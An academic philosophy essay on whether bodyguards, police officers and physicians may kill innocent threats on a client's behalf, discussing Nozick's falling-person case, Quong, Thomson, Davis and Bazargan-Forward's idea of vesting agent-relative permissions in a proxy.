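# May a bodyguard, police officer or hired protector kill an innocent threat?

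## Why it matters who does the defending

Self-defence and the defence of others are among the few situations in which most people think it permissible to kill someone on purpose. Philosophers ask what makes such killings permissible, whom one may kill, and who may do the killing. The last question matters in practice because many defenders are paid. Bodyguards, security contractors, protection details and police officers carry weapons to protect other people's lives. Their use of force usually needs no special justification, because the people they use it against are attacking someone wrongfully, and anyone who can stop a wrongful attack may do so. It is harder to justify killing a threat who has done nothing wrong. Many philosophers hold that a person may kill such a threat to save their own life, but that an uninvolved stranger may not do it for them. A hired protector resembles the stranger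 because the life in danger is someone else's, but protecting that life is the protector's job.

Suppose a client who has hired a guard is stuck at the bottom of a well. A gust of wind blows a passer-by over the edge, and she falls towards the client. If nobody intervenes, she will land on the client, who will die but break her fall, so she will survive. The guard stands at the rim, in no danger, holding the only weapon, a ray gun that would vaporise her in mid-air. The client cannot move aside, and nobody can save both of them. May the guard fire? Everyone knows all these facts, so the question is about objective permissibility (what a person may do given all the facts), not subjective permissibility (what a person may do given their evidence).

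The falling person comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where the person at the bottom of the well has the ray gun. The only change here is that the gun belongs to someone at the top who is paid to protect the person below.

### Liability, lesser evils and innocent threats

The usual justification for a defensive killing is liability. A person is liable to a harm when they have lost the right not to suffer it, so inflicting it does not wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a man trying to murder someone out of jealousy, whose victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The attacker has no valid complaint about the grenade, is owed no compensation, and may not fight back.

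Under a lesser-evil justification, by contrast, the person harmed keeps the right not to be harmed, and the harm is permissible only because it prevents a much greater one. In the standard example, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Because the workman has not forfeited his right, turning the trolley is justified only if it saves many more people than it kills, and many people think someone owes compensation for his death.

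*Authority and Harm* explains that if John is liable to be killed, or if killing him will save many innocent lives, any agent may potentially act on that fact. Both justifications are therefore agent-neutral. An agent-relative permission belongs only to particular people. For example, someone who refuses to give up a leg to save a stranger's life may point out that the leg is theirs, but a third party choosing between the stranger's life and that leg could not give this reason.

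The passer-by in the well is a nonresponsible threat, or innocent threat, meaning a person who will harm someone but bears no moral responsibility for it. The philosopher Michael Otsuka counts a person as responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware of their danger. A person can meet these conditions without being blameworthy. A careful motorist whose car skids towards a pedestrian is blameless, but she knew that driving carries some risk, and on one prominent view that is enough to make her liable.

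Some nonresponsible threats are people who act. In *Self-Defense* (1991), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a truck driver who chases someone around a meadow because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. His target cannot outrun the truck but has an anti-tank gun. The driver is an innocent aggressor, because he is trying to run someone down but is not at fault. Nozick's falling person, who does not act at all, is a passive threat.

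Neither agent-neutral justification easily fits the well case. Killing the passer-by to save the client takes one life and saves one, so it is not the lesser evil. And if people become liable to be killed only through something they are responsible for, she is not liable either.

### The weight of one's own life

Even so, many people who hear Nozick's case think that the person at the bottom may fire. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong agrees. In a 2012 interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense*, he argued that the falling person does not forfeit her right not to be killed, because an unconscious person who has gone over a cliff can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. But he thinks the person at the bottom has an agent-relative permission to infringe that right, because morality has to leave individuals some room to give their own lives more weight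 than those lives have from an impersonal point of view.

Philosophers first used permissions of this kind to explain why people need not make very large sacrifices to help others. Critics objected that if people may give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help, it is hard to see why they may not do so when deciding whether to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several theorists of defence, including Quong, embraced the conclusion that they may.

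Those who think a victim may kill an innocent threat must also explain where that permission stops. In Thomson's example, captors put a plump baby in a dungeon with a starving prisoner, and nobody thinks he may eat it. Quong's answer is a ban on using people. Following Warren Quinn, he distinguishes harm that removes a person who is a problem from harm that exploits a person who is an opportunity. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a discussion of Quong's 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, describes his test as whether the act could still succeed if the person harmed, and that person's property, were not there. If the passer-by were not in the well, the client would be safe, so killing her does not use her. But if a bystander grabbed as a shield against a bullet were not there, the defence would fail. The victim's permission therefore covers the ray gun but not the human shield.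 To extend the test to people who merely stand in the way of an escape, Quong counts using the space a person has a right to occupy as using that person. Critics, including Otsuka, dispute this extension.

A stranger standing at the rim of the well with the gun may also give extra weight to their own life, but that life is not in danger. The two people in danger, the client and the passer-by, have done nothing wrong. Quong regards this as a tragic conflict between moral equals. On views like his, if the passer-by had a gun, she would also be permitted to shoot the client to stop the client from shooting her. Each would be firing to save their own life, and the stranger does not have that reason. A stranger who shot the passer-by would infringe a right that she still has, and would kill one innocent person to save another.

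Some defenders of these permissions extend the extra weight a person may give her own life to the lives of people with whom she has a special relationship, so that a mother at the rim might fire to save her son. Thomson, replying to an earlier version of the view by Nancy Davis, thought this extension absurd. She argued that whatever I may do to save my own life, I may surely do to save someone I love, but then no one else may defend a man whom nobody loves because he is a bore, in circumstances where someone could defend a charming man. Her argument is not quite decisive, because many things that people may count on from others do depend on who is attached to them, and a defender of partiality can add defence to the list. Still, the bore's position is uncomfortably close to the client's, since the only person at the rim is paid to protect the client and does not love him.

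It is also unclear whether a contract can close the gap. Cécile Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, agrees with Quong that personal prerogatives help to explain why people may sometimes kill innocent threats. She also argues that a bodyguard's contract creates two separate obligations: to accept greater burdens in rescuing the client than the guard would otherwise have to bear, and to observe a stricter version of the ordinary duty not to harm the client. The guard owes both obligations to the client. The passer-by is not a party to the contract, and the client has no power to waive her right not to be killed.

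All this assumes that she still has the right, and Uwe Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, objects that Quong has not justified this assumption. Steinhoff is responding to a later paper in which Quong uses another of Thomson's thought experiments. Music lovers have plugged an unconscious violinist into your circulatory system without your consent, and he will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Almost everyone thinks that you may unplug him. Quong starts from this permission and believes that it is partly explained by a limited permission to let serious harm befall people who have forfeited no rights. Steinhoff replies that the violinist never had a right to stay connected, so unplugging him infringes no right. Quong himself holds that infringing a right creates a claim to compensation, yet, as Steinhoff points out, no Western legal system would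 let the violinist's dependants sue for wrongful death. More generally, Steinhoff objects that Quong takes it for granted that people lose rights only through their own responsible action. Someone might lose a right in another way, or might never have had it.

This exposes a gap in the argument but does not show that the passer-by lacks the right. The violinist depends on the continued use of somebody else's body, which is a plausible reason for denying him a claim to it, whereas the passer-by is not asking to use anything. It also matters whom she would lack the right against. If she has no right against anyone not to be killed, a stranger who kills her wrongs her no more than the client would. But she may lack the right only against the client, just as the violinist's lack of a claim concerns the particular person he is plugged into. In that case, her lacking it does not help to justify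 a stranger in killing her.

### Thomson and Otsuka

Thomson thinks an innocent threat has no right against anybody not to be killed to save the person they threaten. Her argument begins with the drugged driver, who has no right to kill the person in the meadow. At most he has an excuse, even if it is a complete one. So if he kills that person, he will violate their right not to be killed, even though he is not at fault. Someone who is about to violate that right, and whom only death will stop, has no right not to be killed to prevent the violation. Thomson then argues that a person can violate a right without acting, just as they can without being at fault, so the argument also covers the falling person. The killing is therefore permissible because of an "entirely impersonal fact", and a third party may act on it too, although Thomson adds that the third party may also prefer to do nothing.

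The argument is weakest at its last step. Several critics have objected that if landing on someone can violate a right, then falling stones violate rights. Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties to breach, but this does less to answer the worry that nobody can have a duty not to do what they are wholly unable to avoid. Helen Frowe agrees that third parties may often kill innocent threats, but she doesn't claim that such threats violate rights. She argues that people have a special, enforceable duty to accept harm to prevent their own bodies from killing others. Where that duty doesn't extend to accepting death, she justifies the rest of the harm as the lesser evil.

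Otsuka goes in the opposite direction. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a blog post on his book of that name, describes an argument that starts from the bystander. Otsuka holds that it is wrong to kill a bystander to save oneself. He sees no morally relevant difference between the bystander and the innocent threat, or between the innocent threat and the innocent aggressor, so he concludes that it is wrong to kill any of them. The post calls this conclusion surprising and counterintuitive.

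Jeff McMahan published an argument similar to Otsuka's in 1994, the same year as Otsuka's original article, and tried to strengthen it in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018). He imagines a victim who can stop a murderer only by first shooting an innocent person standing in the line of fire. Killing her removes an obstacle and does not use her, just as vaporising the falling person does, yet it seems plainly wrong. Frowe replies that the falling person will herself kill the victim, whereas the person in the line of fire will not. McMahan doubts that this difference can matter when the falling person has no control over where she lands. He shares the intuition that the victim may vaporise the falling person, but attributes it partly to confusing a permission with an excuse and partly to habits of judgement formed by thinking about ordinary, guilty attackers. He acknowledges that his argument could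 fail if Quong is right that people may give some priority to their own lives, since a prohibition on third parties need not then bind the victim.

The guard's position is not puzzling on either of these views. If Thomson is right, anyone with a ray gun may kill the passer-by, even a tourist at the rim, so the guard needs no special permission. If Otsuka is right, not even the client may kill her, so the client has no permission to pass on. The puzzle arises only for those who think that the client may fire and that a stranger may not. Quong's account is the most developed position of this sort, but anyone who accepts both judgements faces the puzzle, whatever they think explains them.

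### Three answers

There are three arguments that the guard has a permission the stranger lacks. One appeals to agency. On this view, the guard fires on the client's behalf and so acts on the client's own permission. Saba Bazargan-Forward calls this vesting, in which the client extends an agent-relative permission to cover the guard's conduct without giving it up.

Another answer is based on role morality, the view that holding a role can change what a person may or must do. On this answer, the guard's permission to kill comes from the job of putting a particular person's safety first, rather than from the client's own permission.

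The remaining answer is based on public authority, the power of a legitimate state to authorise or order, through its officials, acts that private people may not do. *Authority and Harm* contains a strong version of this answer, in which a legitimate command can justify a harm even when it violates someone's rights and does too little good to outweigh those rights.

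## The physician paid to save one life by ending another

Paid defenders entered this debate through the ethics of abortion. A woman whose pregnancy will kill her normally engages a physician to end it, and the physician's own life is not in danger. Nancy Davis (1984), in *Abortion and Self-Defense*, argues that the woman's right of self-defence therefore does much less to justify the abortion than people had supposed. She writes mainly against philosophers who oppose abortion except when the woman's life is at stake, and who defend the exception as self-defence. For the sake of argument, she grants that the fetus is a person with a right to life. She thinks that the woman may seek the abortion and that the physician may perform it, but she objects to the reason usually given.

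She focuses on cases in which only one of the two can live. Suppose a doctor diagnoses cervical cancer early in a pregnancy. The pregnancy speeds up the cancer, and the preferred treatments endanger the fetus. If nobody intervenes, the fetus may be born safely but the woman will die. As in the well case, neither of the people at risk has done anything wrong, and someone who is in no danger can decide which of them survives.

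Other writers saw no difficulty in the physician's role. Donald Regan thought it obvious that a doctor may help if the woman may defend herself. L. W. Sumner held that a right to defend oneself against the fetus includes a right to call on others for help. Baruch Brody, who opposed nearly all abortions, thought it irrelevant that the abortionist, rather than the woman, destroys the fetus. Davis thinks they are wrong to be so confident, and she explains why with an example of two climbers.

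### Alice and Ben

Alice and Ben are mountain climbing when a rockslide threatens to sweep Ben off his ledge. Alice is on a narrow ledge below him. If Ben falls straight down, as he almost certainly will, he will land on her and kill her, but he is unlikely to be seriously hurt. Alice can save herself by tugging his rope to deflect his fall, but then he will tumble down the mountain to his death. Some readers may think that climbers accept such risks, so Davis adds a second case, in which a gust of wind sweeps David off a roof above Claire, a pedestrian. Davis gives the same verdict in both cases.

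That verdict is that Alice may tug the rope, but it is difficult to say why. Several earlier writers had argued that an attacker's moral innocence does not matter, and that a victim may kill anyone who lacks "technical" innocence, meaning anyone whose movements or mere presence endanger the victim's life. Ben is technically guilty, but only through bad luck. People who are falling are not generally more dangerous, more hostile or less deserving than the people underneath them. Alice therefore cannot claim that her survival would be better or fairer than Ben's. She can say only that her life has greater value to her than his does, and Davis thinks this is enough to give her an agent-relative permission to save it.

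Ben's life has a greater value to him than Alice's, so he has the same permission. He may try to land on Alice's ledge, even though this will kill her. Davis does not find the conflict troubling, because two people can each be permitted to attempt something that only one of them can achieve. But she does not think the permission covers everything that would help Ben survive. If Alice survived the impact, Davis doubts that he could permissibly hasten her death by taking her warm clothing or her share of the food.

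The problem arises when a bystander can reach the rope. If Alice's permission obliged bystanders to help her, Ben's identical permission would oblige them to help him. A bystander would then have a duty both to deflect Ben and to help him resist. Permissions can conflict harmlessly, but Davis finds it very disturbing to suppose that one person could have inconsistent duties. She adds that most people who believe in moral rights deny that even a right to life entitles people to whatever they need to stay alive. A permission is weaker than a right, so it can hardly entitle them to more.

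Davis objects to the suggestion that the bystander may help Alice but need not. She argues that the bystander does not have Alice's reason, because Alice cannot go on living if she dies, whereas someone who loves her might only not want to go on living without her. And if Alice's attachment to her life were enough to permit helping her against Ben, Ben's attachment to his would permit helping him against Alice. Davis doubts that the bystander may therefore choose which of them to help. She thinks that favouring one of two people with equally strong claims needs a justification, and that the bystander might have to toss a coin.

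This last step is not secure. On most views, a passer-by who can pull only one of two drowning strangers out of a river does nothing wrong by pulling out the nearer one without tossing a coin. But the bystander on the mountain would kill Ben by tugging the rope and let Alice die by leaving it alone, and most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die. Davis thinks there are several rather muddled distinctions between the two, and she gives this difference no weight here. Anyone who does give it weight will probably reach the stricter conclusion that the bystander may not kill Ben even if the coin favours Alice. The same would apply to a physician who has no further reason for preferring the woman.

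Davis does not extend the argument to every innocent attacker. If the attacker is psychotic, she thinks any disinterested person may side with the victim, because the attacker is more likely to harm others later. She also says that he has in some sense done something to weaken his claim to equal treatment. The appeal to future danger at least gives everyone the same reason, but it depends on a prediction. It would not apply to Thomson's drugged truck driver if the drug were about to wear off for good. Whether either reason is good enough matters a great deal for police officers, who meet people in psychosis through their work.

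### What a fee can justify

The argument about Alice and Ben concerns a disinterested third party, and a physician with a patient is not obviously disinterested. Davis allows in a footnote that someone with a special obligation or relationship to one of the parties may be permitted, or even obliged, to take that party's side when a disinterested person could not. She therefore needs a further argument to exclude the professional, and she offers one in reply to Philip Devine's suggestion that a physician might favour the woman because the physician has closer ties to her than to the fetus.

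Davis answers that there may be no such ties, since the woman might arrive in a coma at a hospital where nobody knows her. A fetus can never form close ties with a physician, so the proposal puts every fetus at a disadvantage from the start. Davis accepts that people may sometimes favour those close to them, but says we are very reluctant to allow this when the ties are purely financial or professional. She thinks physicians would act wrongly if they let a pregnant woman die because powerful senior colleagues served on the local "Friends of the Fetus" committee. They also would not act rightly if they performed the abortion "simply because" someone offered them a fee and nobody offered one for refusing.

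In both examples the physician acts for personal advantage, in one case a career and in the other money. The examples are good evidence that a benefit to the physician is no reason to prefer one life to another, but much weaker evidence against professional ties in general, because in neither is the physician's reason an undertaking to look after someone. Suppose a weak swimmer pays a companion to watch over her in the sea. She and a stranger both get into difficulty, and the companion can reach only one of them. The companion may surely save the client, and probably ought to, because she went into the water relying on the companion's promise. A volunteer who had made the same promise would have the same reason to save her, so the money is not what justifies the choice. Davis's objection from fees therefore shows that a fee alone cannot justify partiality, but it does not rule out other kinds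 of paid partiality.

The swimmer's companion, however, does not kill anyone. Suppose instead that Alice has hired a guide to keep her safe, and the guide is holding Ben's rope. Like the passer-by in the well, Ben is not a party to the contract. If a promise to Alice could remove his right not to be killed, people could make any killing permissible by contracting for it. So to justify tugging the rope, the guide must show that someone on the mountain was already permitted to tug it, or find a reason that does not come from the contract.

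Ben could hire a guide too. If payment were enough, each guide would be permitted to defeat the other. This is not absurd in itself, since on Davis's view Alice and Ben may already try to defeat each other. A single guide hired by both of them is a harder case. If the job included killing whoever endangered a client, this guide would have the inconsistent duties that Davis thought nobody could have. The natural solution is that neither contract included a duty to kill the other climber. A physician who has accepted both the woman and the fetus as patients is in much the same position.

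The unfairness that Davis found in Devine's proposal is less severe among adults, because the passer-by in the well could in principle have brought her own guard, while a fetus can never hire a physician. But most people cannot afford a guard, and a rule that let paid guards kill innocent threats would shift the risk of dying from those who can afford one to everyone else.

### Coin tosses, gratitude and dependence

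Brody accepted the symmetry between the woman and the fetus. He argued that if both have the same right to life and only one can survive, people should choose between them by a fair random method, such as tossing a coin. Because he thought it irrelevant who performs the abortion, the woman would have to abide by the result even if she could end the pregnancy without help. Davis finds this very implausible. Her own argument avoids this conclusion because it separates what a victim may do from what a helper may do. Someone could accept her argument and hold that a woman may perform an abortion on herself but that no doctor may assist her. Davis rejects that position too, but it is consistent, and it shows that a permission may be of little use to someone who needs help to act on it.

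To distinguish the two lives, Alan Donagan suggested that the fetus owes its mother a debt of gratitude for its life, while she owes it no such debt. Davis replies that this makes pregnancy a continuing favour, and a woman who stops doing someone a favour does not wrong them. The argument would therefore permit many abortions when the woman's life is not in danger, which is more than Donagan wanted. It is also odd to attribute a debt to a being that has never done anything.

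Davis thinks the gratitude proposal is a distorted version of a better argument. The fetus lives off the woman's body and burdens her. She has to consider it when she drives a car, lifts a bucket or takes an aspirin, and the pregnancy alters her hormones and so, in Davis's view, her self. If this asymmetry gives the woman the stronger claim to survive, a physician or anyone else with the necessary skill can act on that claim. The physician then doesn't need a fee or a share in the woman's attachment to her own life to justify acting.

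This solution makes it difficult to keep assuming that the fetus is a person in the full sense. The fetus has done nothing to forfeit equal standing, so if its claim is weaker, it must have been weaker from the beginning. Davis also concedes that it is unclear why dependence should matter so much. A fetus developing in vitro does not depend on a woman's body, yet people do not think this makes its claims any stronger. And in the cases she is discussing, whichever of the two survives will no longer depend on the other. Even if the asymmetry helps justify the physician's choice, it does not help justify a bodyguard's, because Ben is not living off Alice's body and the passer-by is not living off the client's.

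Hewitt (2022), in *The Indefensible Self-Defense Argument*, questions whether the threatened person has permission to kill in the first place. Hewitt notes that the self-defence argument for abortion fails at once if McMahan is right about innocent threats, but sets that view aside and describes a man who uses a mind-control device to make an innocent person have sexual contact with him, and who then changes his mind. Hewitt argues that the man may not kill that person, even if nothing else would end the contact, because he brought the situation about. A client who had lured the passer-by to the edge of the well might likewise lose the permission to fire, and would then have none to pass on to a guard. Hewitt's case does not threaten Davis's verdict about the woman, because Davis argues that even a woman who took no precautions against pregnancy is not responsible for a danger to her life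 that she did not foresee.

### Inheriting the patient's leeway

The idea that a physician might take over part of the patient's moral position appears in a later dispute about anti-abortion violence. Williams (2022), in *On Anti-Abortion Violence*, argues that anyone who regards the fetus as a person will find it hard to explain why nobody may use serious force to prevent wrongful abortions. He does not recommend such force. Almost everyone, including most opponents of abortion, condemns it, and he treats this condemnation as a reason to reject views that would justify it.

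David Hershenov and Phil Reed (2021), in *How Not to Defend the Unborn*, try to show that opponents of abortion can consistently condemn the violence. Drawing on the philosopher Frances Kamm, they argue that abortion resembles refusing to give someone life-saving aid, and that it is wrong to kill people who kill to avoid giving such aid. But the woman is the one giving the aid, so the argument needs a further step to show that killing her doctor is wrong. Stephen Kershnar (2021), in *The Strong Pro-Life Position Is Committed to the Nazi-Worker Analogy*, part of an online discussion with Hershenov and Reed, describes this step as the claim that the doctor, acting as the woman's agent, "inherits some of the moral leeway" she has.

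Kershnar rejects the claim. He imagines a secret panel of eminent judges that reviews the cases of serial batterers and rapists acquitted on technicalities and sends vigilantes to kill those it finds guilty. He stipulates that the vigilantes have as strong a partial justification as an abortion doctor has. He says it still seems permissible to use lethal force to protect their targets. He recognises that the vigilantes, unlike the doctor, are not agents of the person under threat, but thinks he could adjust the example to remove the difference. As he tells it, though, the example cannot test inheritance, because the vigilantes have nobody to inherit from. It shows at most that a partial justification does not always protect a killer from defensive force.

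Hershenov's own version of the claim, in the same discussion, concerns immunity from attack. He assumes that nobody may crush a woman's hands to stop her taking an abortion pill. Nobody could destroy her hands if they were prosthetic either, and he thinks the same is true of an ownerless tool she has picked up. He then extends this immunity from the tool to the doctor. This last step is the doubtful one, because a doctor, unlike a tool, can refuse and must answer for agreeing. Even if the step succeeds, it doesn't give the doctor permission to kill. Picking pockets is wrong even though nobody may shoot a pickpocket, and Hershenov thinks the doctor can likewise be immune while acting wrongly. If a bodyguard had a similar immunity, nobody could permissibly use lethal force against him, but he might still wrong the passer-by by firing.

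Williams attacks the idea of inheritance with three variations on Thomson's violinist, in which one person, A, keeps another, B, alive with her body. In the first, A is giving more than she owes and wants to stop. She cannot disconnect herself, so she asks C to do it. Williams says that C lets B die and does not kill him. In the second, A wants to continue, but B's enemy pays D to sneak into the ward and disconnect them. D kills B, although D's physical act is the same as C's. These two cases suggest that A's consent makes the difference. In the third, A again asks C to disconnect her, but this time she owes B the support. Williams says that C now kills B, as D did, because A has no right to withdraw the support and so cannot authorise anyone else to withdraw it. McMahan and Fiona Woollard disagree, holding that a helper lets B die so long as the body or other resource keeping B alive belongs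 to the person who asks for help.

Williams's principle that people cannot authorise others to do what they have no right to do themselves is hard to deny, at least where nothing else permits the helper to act. It counts against a doctor who relies on a wrongful request, but not against Alice's guide, since Alice may tug the rope herself. The case in which C acts properly does not show that the guide may help her, however. B has no claim to the extra support that A is giving, so C does not wrong B by ending it, whereas Ben, according to Davis, still has his right to life. For the guide to be permitted to help, Alice would have to be able to share a permission to kill someone who has that right. Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that people can give a proxy permissions of this kind.

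## The private bodyguard as the client's agent

In *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy*, Bazargan-Forward relies on a permission that people can use without killing anyone. Suppose a woman and several strangers are drowning, and she can either grab a lifebelt to save herself or push it towards the strangers to save them. Most people think she may save herself. Bazargan-Forward stipulates that she may give her own life five times the weight of anyone else's, so she may save herself if four strangers would drown as a result, but not if six would.

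Now suppose she has cramp and cannot reach the lifebelt, but a guard she has hired is standing on the jetty with it. Most people think an uninvolved person holding the belt ought to throw it to the four. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the guard may throw it to his client, because he may give her life as much weight as she may give it herself. Her contract with the guard would then change how he may treat four people who never agreed to it, although so far only by allowing him not to save them.

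### What vesting is

A client who vests a permission keeps it. If the cramp passes, she may still swim for the lifebelt herself. Vesting therefore differs from transferring a right, which the original holder no longer has, just as someone who sells a car may no longer drive it. Vesting also differs from promising. A guard who promises to protect a client gains a reason to do so, whereas vesting is an answer to the separate question of whether he may do everything that protecting her would take.

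Bazargan-Forward divides a right into a demand on other people, the conduct the right protects, and the status that grounds the right. In the drowning case, the woman can demand that nobody force her to give up the lifebelt. The protected conduct is saving herself at the strangers' expense, and the grounding status is that the life at stake is hers. When she vests the permission in the guard, the protected conduct expands to include his throwing her the belt. The demand and the status stay with her, because the life at stake is still hers.

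The guard therefore cannot use the fivefold weight for his own purposes, such as rescuing a friend who is also in the water, and his fondness for his client does not increase it. The permission remains hers, so it lapses if she waives it. If she shouts to him to save the others, he may no longer put her first, whatever the contract says.

Bazargan-Forward also requires agreement, recognition and publicity. The agreement has to be mutual, so an admirer who privately resolves to put a film star's life first gains no new permission. Recognition and publicity matter because other people have a stake in the arrangement. Without these two conditions, a rescuer could always excuse favouritism afterwards by citing an understanding nobody else knew of.

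Treating the woman's permission as a right at all is a substantial assumption. In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Daniel Muñoz argues that familiar kinds of rights cannot ground prerogatives, which are permissions not to harm oneself for the greater good. He thinks only waivable rights against oneself, which are much stranger, could ground them. Such rights would fit one part of Bazargan-Forward's account, because the client could end the guard's permission by waiving her right. They fit the rest less well, because a right against oneself binds only the person who holds it, and it is not obvious how a guard could rely on it to justify leaving four strangers to drown.

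### Sharing a permission that belongs to one person

Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), answers a version of the objection that nobody can share an agent-relative permission because it belongs by definition to a particular person. Lazar argues that the duties people owe to their families, friends and comrades can help to justify killing people who are not liable to be killed, and that soldiers can act on those duties for the whole community. He concedes that his duty to protect his wife does not by itself give anyone else a reason to protect her. But if he authorises someone to act for him and that person accepts, the agent "should enjoy the same permission" that he has. He compares the agent to a bailiff collecting a debt, who without the creditor's authority would "just be some guy trying to take your car".

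Lazar thinks the objection confuses two kinds of reason that the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished. Some reasons are satisfied only if a particular person acts on them. A father has a reason to look after his son himself, and he does not satisfy it by paying someone else to do so. But when the son's life is in danger, the father has most reason to want somebody to protect his son. Similarly, a client about to be crushed has a reason to want to survive, but no special reason to be the one who fires.

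This removes the conceptual objection, but the bailiff is a poor model for the guard. The debtor already owes the money, so the bailiff wrongs nobody by collecting it. The passer-by in the well owes the client nothing, and on the view that creates the puzzle, she still has her right not to be killed. Most permissions that people exercise through agents concern their own property or debts owed to them. It is hard to think of an everyday case in which someone authorises an agent to infringe an innocent person's rights.

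Lazar's other example is closer. He imagines a village of 100 families with almost no institutions. Marauders attack on horseback, each with an innocent person tied to the horse as a shield, so the villagers cannot fight back without endangering the innocent. Lazar thinks each villager may still fight, partly because of the duty to protect loved ones. After the attack, the villagers appoint their best fighters as a militia. Lazar sees no reason why each villager's justification should disappear when the marauders return, merely because the village now has a better way of defending itself.

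The example is persuasive, but it involves many villagers as well as delegation. A militia protecting 100 families may have a lesser-evil justification, which would not depend on anyone's authority. To isolate the effect of delegation, we need a case in which one militiaman protects one villager from one marauder by killing one innocent shield. It is much less clear that the militiaman may shoot in that case, or that the villager could have done so.

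In *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016), Lazar applies the idea to proportionality, the requirement that a war's harms not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. He argues that authorisation allows reasons to pass from the members of a community to the people who fight for it, which makes their war more likely to be proportionate. Fighting without authorisation is also morally bad in itself. A war authorised by a democracy could therefore be proportionate even if an unauthorised war that caused the same deaths and prevented the same harms would be disproportionate. Lazar calls this a transfer of reasons, but citizens presumably keep their own reasons when they authorise an army, so it is closer to what Bazargan-Forward calls vesting.

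Other philosophers support delegation. Lazar credits Fabre with a similar argument in a 2009 article about killing to rescue others, and Fabre returns to the idea in her book *Cosmopolitan War*. Quong supports delegated permissions in *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, the paper Steinhoff attacked. If the permission Quong gives the client can be delegated, the guard may fire.

Many theorists of war would reject the idea that acting on a client's behalf can add to what a bodyguard may do. Jonathan Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, describes an influential group, the reductivists, who think that the same moral principles govern war and private violence. They usually add that liability and lesser evil are the only justifications for killing people without their consent, which leaves no room for a further permission based on acting for someone else. But if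 those were the only justifications, the client would not be permitted to kill the passer-by either, since neither applies. Parry also points out that even if the same principles govern war and private violence, those principles might themselves give extra permissions to people who act for others.

### When the client refuses

Thomson held that whenever one person may kill an attacker, somebody else may do so in that person's defence. Parry challenges this in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) with a case in which the attacker is fully guilty. A man who hates the victim is sawing through the cable of the lift the victim is in. A passing rescuer could shoot the man, but the victim, who is deeply committed to non-violence, refuses her help. Many people think she would be wrong to shoot. She would not wrong the attacker, because he is liable to be killed. If she would wrong anyone,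 it would be the victim, who is entitled to decide whether others use force to defend his life.

Parry requires only that victims have not validly refused defence, since requiring advance consent would make it wrong to defend someone who is asleep. Vesting is stricter because it requires the victim's agreement. A rescuer may defend an unconscious stranger from a murderer, because the murderer is liable and the stranger has not refused. But vesting would not justify vaporising an innocent threat to that stranger, who has not agreed to anything. It could justify doing so for a client who hired the rescuer the day before and has since fainted.

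Parry's condition can only remove permissions. He distinguishes the existence of a justification for defensive harm from a particular person's standing to act on it. In the lift case, the attacker's liability justifies the harm, but the victim's refusal removes the rescuer's standing to inflict it. In the well case, the agency answer needs the client's agreement both to give the guard standing to defend the client and to justify killing the passer-by, but the agreement only gives the guard standing.

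A client's refusal of defence can also weaken a guard's lesser-evil justification. Parry argues that people have the power to exclude their own good from the reasons others may act on. If a victim validly refuses defence, a rescuer may not count the benefit to that victim as a reason to harm innocent people. Suppose a driver who has fainted at the wheel is about to run over a family of six, and their guard can stop the car only by killing the driver. With six lives at stake, the guard may well have a lesser-evil justification. But if five adults in the family have told him never to kill an innocent person for their sake, he may weigh only the remaining client's life against the driver's, and one life is too few to justify the killing as the lesser evil. He would then need that client's vested permission.

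The refusals matter less when the threat is guilty. Parry imagines kidnappers torturing ten members of a religious group, eight of whom refuse armed rescue and two of whom want it. He thinks it clearly permissible to shoot the kidnappers and free everyone, because the eight's commitment to non-violence does not entitle them to decide whether the other two are defended. Since the kidnappers are liable, the rescuer can justify shooting them without counting the benefit to the eight.

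### Whether bought protection is fair

Bazargan-Forward defends vesting with a contractualist argument. Contractualists test a principle by asking whether anyone it affects could reasonably reject it. The four strangers in the water could object that a principle allowing proxies will cost them their lives. But they would also have drowned if the client had been able to reach the lifebelt, and she would have done nothing wrong by taking it. Without proxies, people could use their permission to save themselves only if they happened to be strong, conscious and close to the equipment. The swimmer with cramp can reasonably complain that the people who most need the permission would then get nothing from it.

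The test does not clearly favour her, though. Someone who did not know which of the five people in the water they would be would have a four in five chance of being a stranger, and so would prefer a rule that saved the four. The argument therefore has to compare the client's complaint about being left to drown with each stranger's complaint separately. These complaints are equally serious. Contractualists who compare complaints one by one have trouble explaining why even an uninvolved rescuer should save the greater number, so the comparison may support the guard only because it is too permissive about whom any rescuer may save.

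One of the two fairness objections Bazargan-Forward considers is that rich clients could hire armies of proxies. Part of the answer is that extra guards do not make the client's life count for more. Twelve guards act on one permission, and they may not together leave sixty people to drown because each of them counts the client's life five times. Money does buy a better chance of rescue, but strong swimmers also have a better chance than weak ones, and nobody thinks strong swimmers should have to give up their permission to save themselves. The objection is more serious if the rich hire all the good lifeguards, leaving fewer to watch public beaches. Even then, limiting how many guards one person may hire would deal with the problem more directly than banning vesting.

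The other objection concerns a rescuer who takes money on the spot. He is about to throw the lifebelt to the four when the woman offers him ten thousand pounds. If he agrees, he seems to become her proxy, which would permit him to let the four drown. His case resembles Davis's example of a physician who performs an abortion only for a fee, and it looks just as bad.

A defender of vesting can appeal to the requirement of publicity, since a bargain shouted across the water is hardly public. A better answer is that this bargain leaves the four worse off, whereas the contract with the guard on the jetty did not. The guard was there with a lifebelt only because the client had paid him to come, so the four would have drowned even if she had hired nobody. The rescuer was already there and had a duty to save them, and they die because he sold his help to someone else. On this view, vesting is least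 objectionable when the contract has brought an additional rescuer to the scene.

### From letting die to killing

The same comparison counts against the guard at the well. If the client had not hired him, the passer-by would have landed on the client and survived, so she dies because the guard is there. Bazargan-Forward's main argument covers only cases where a proxy forgoes a greater good, as the guard on the jetty does by leaving the four to drown. It needs further support to cover killing.

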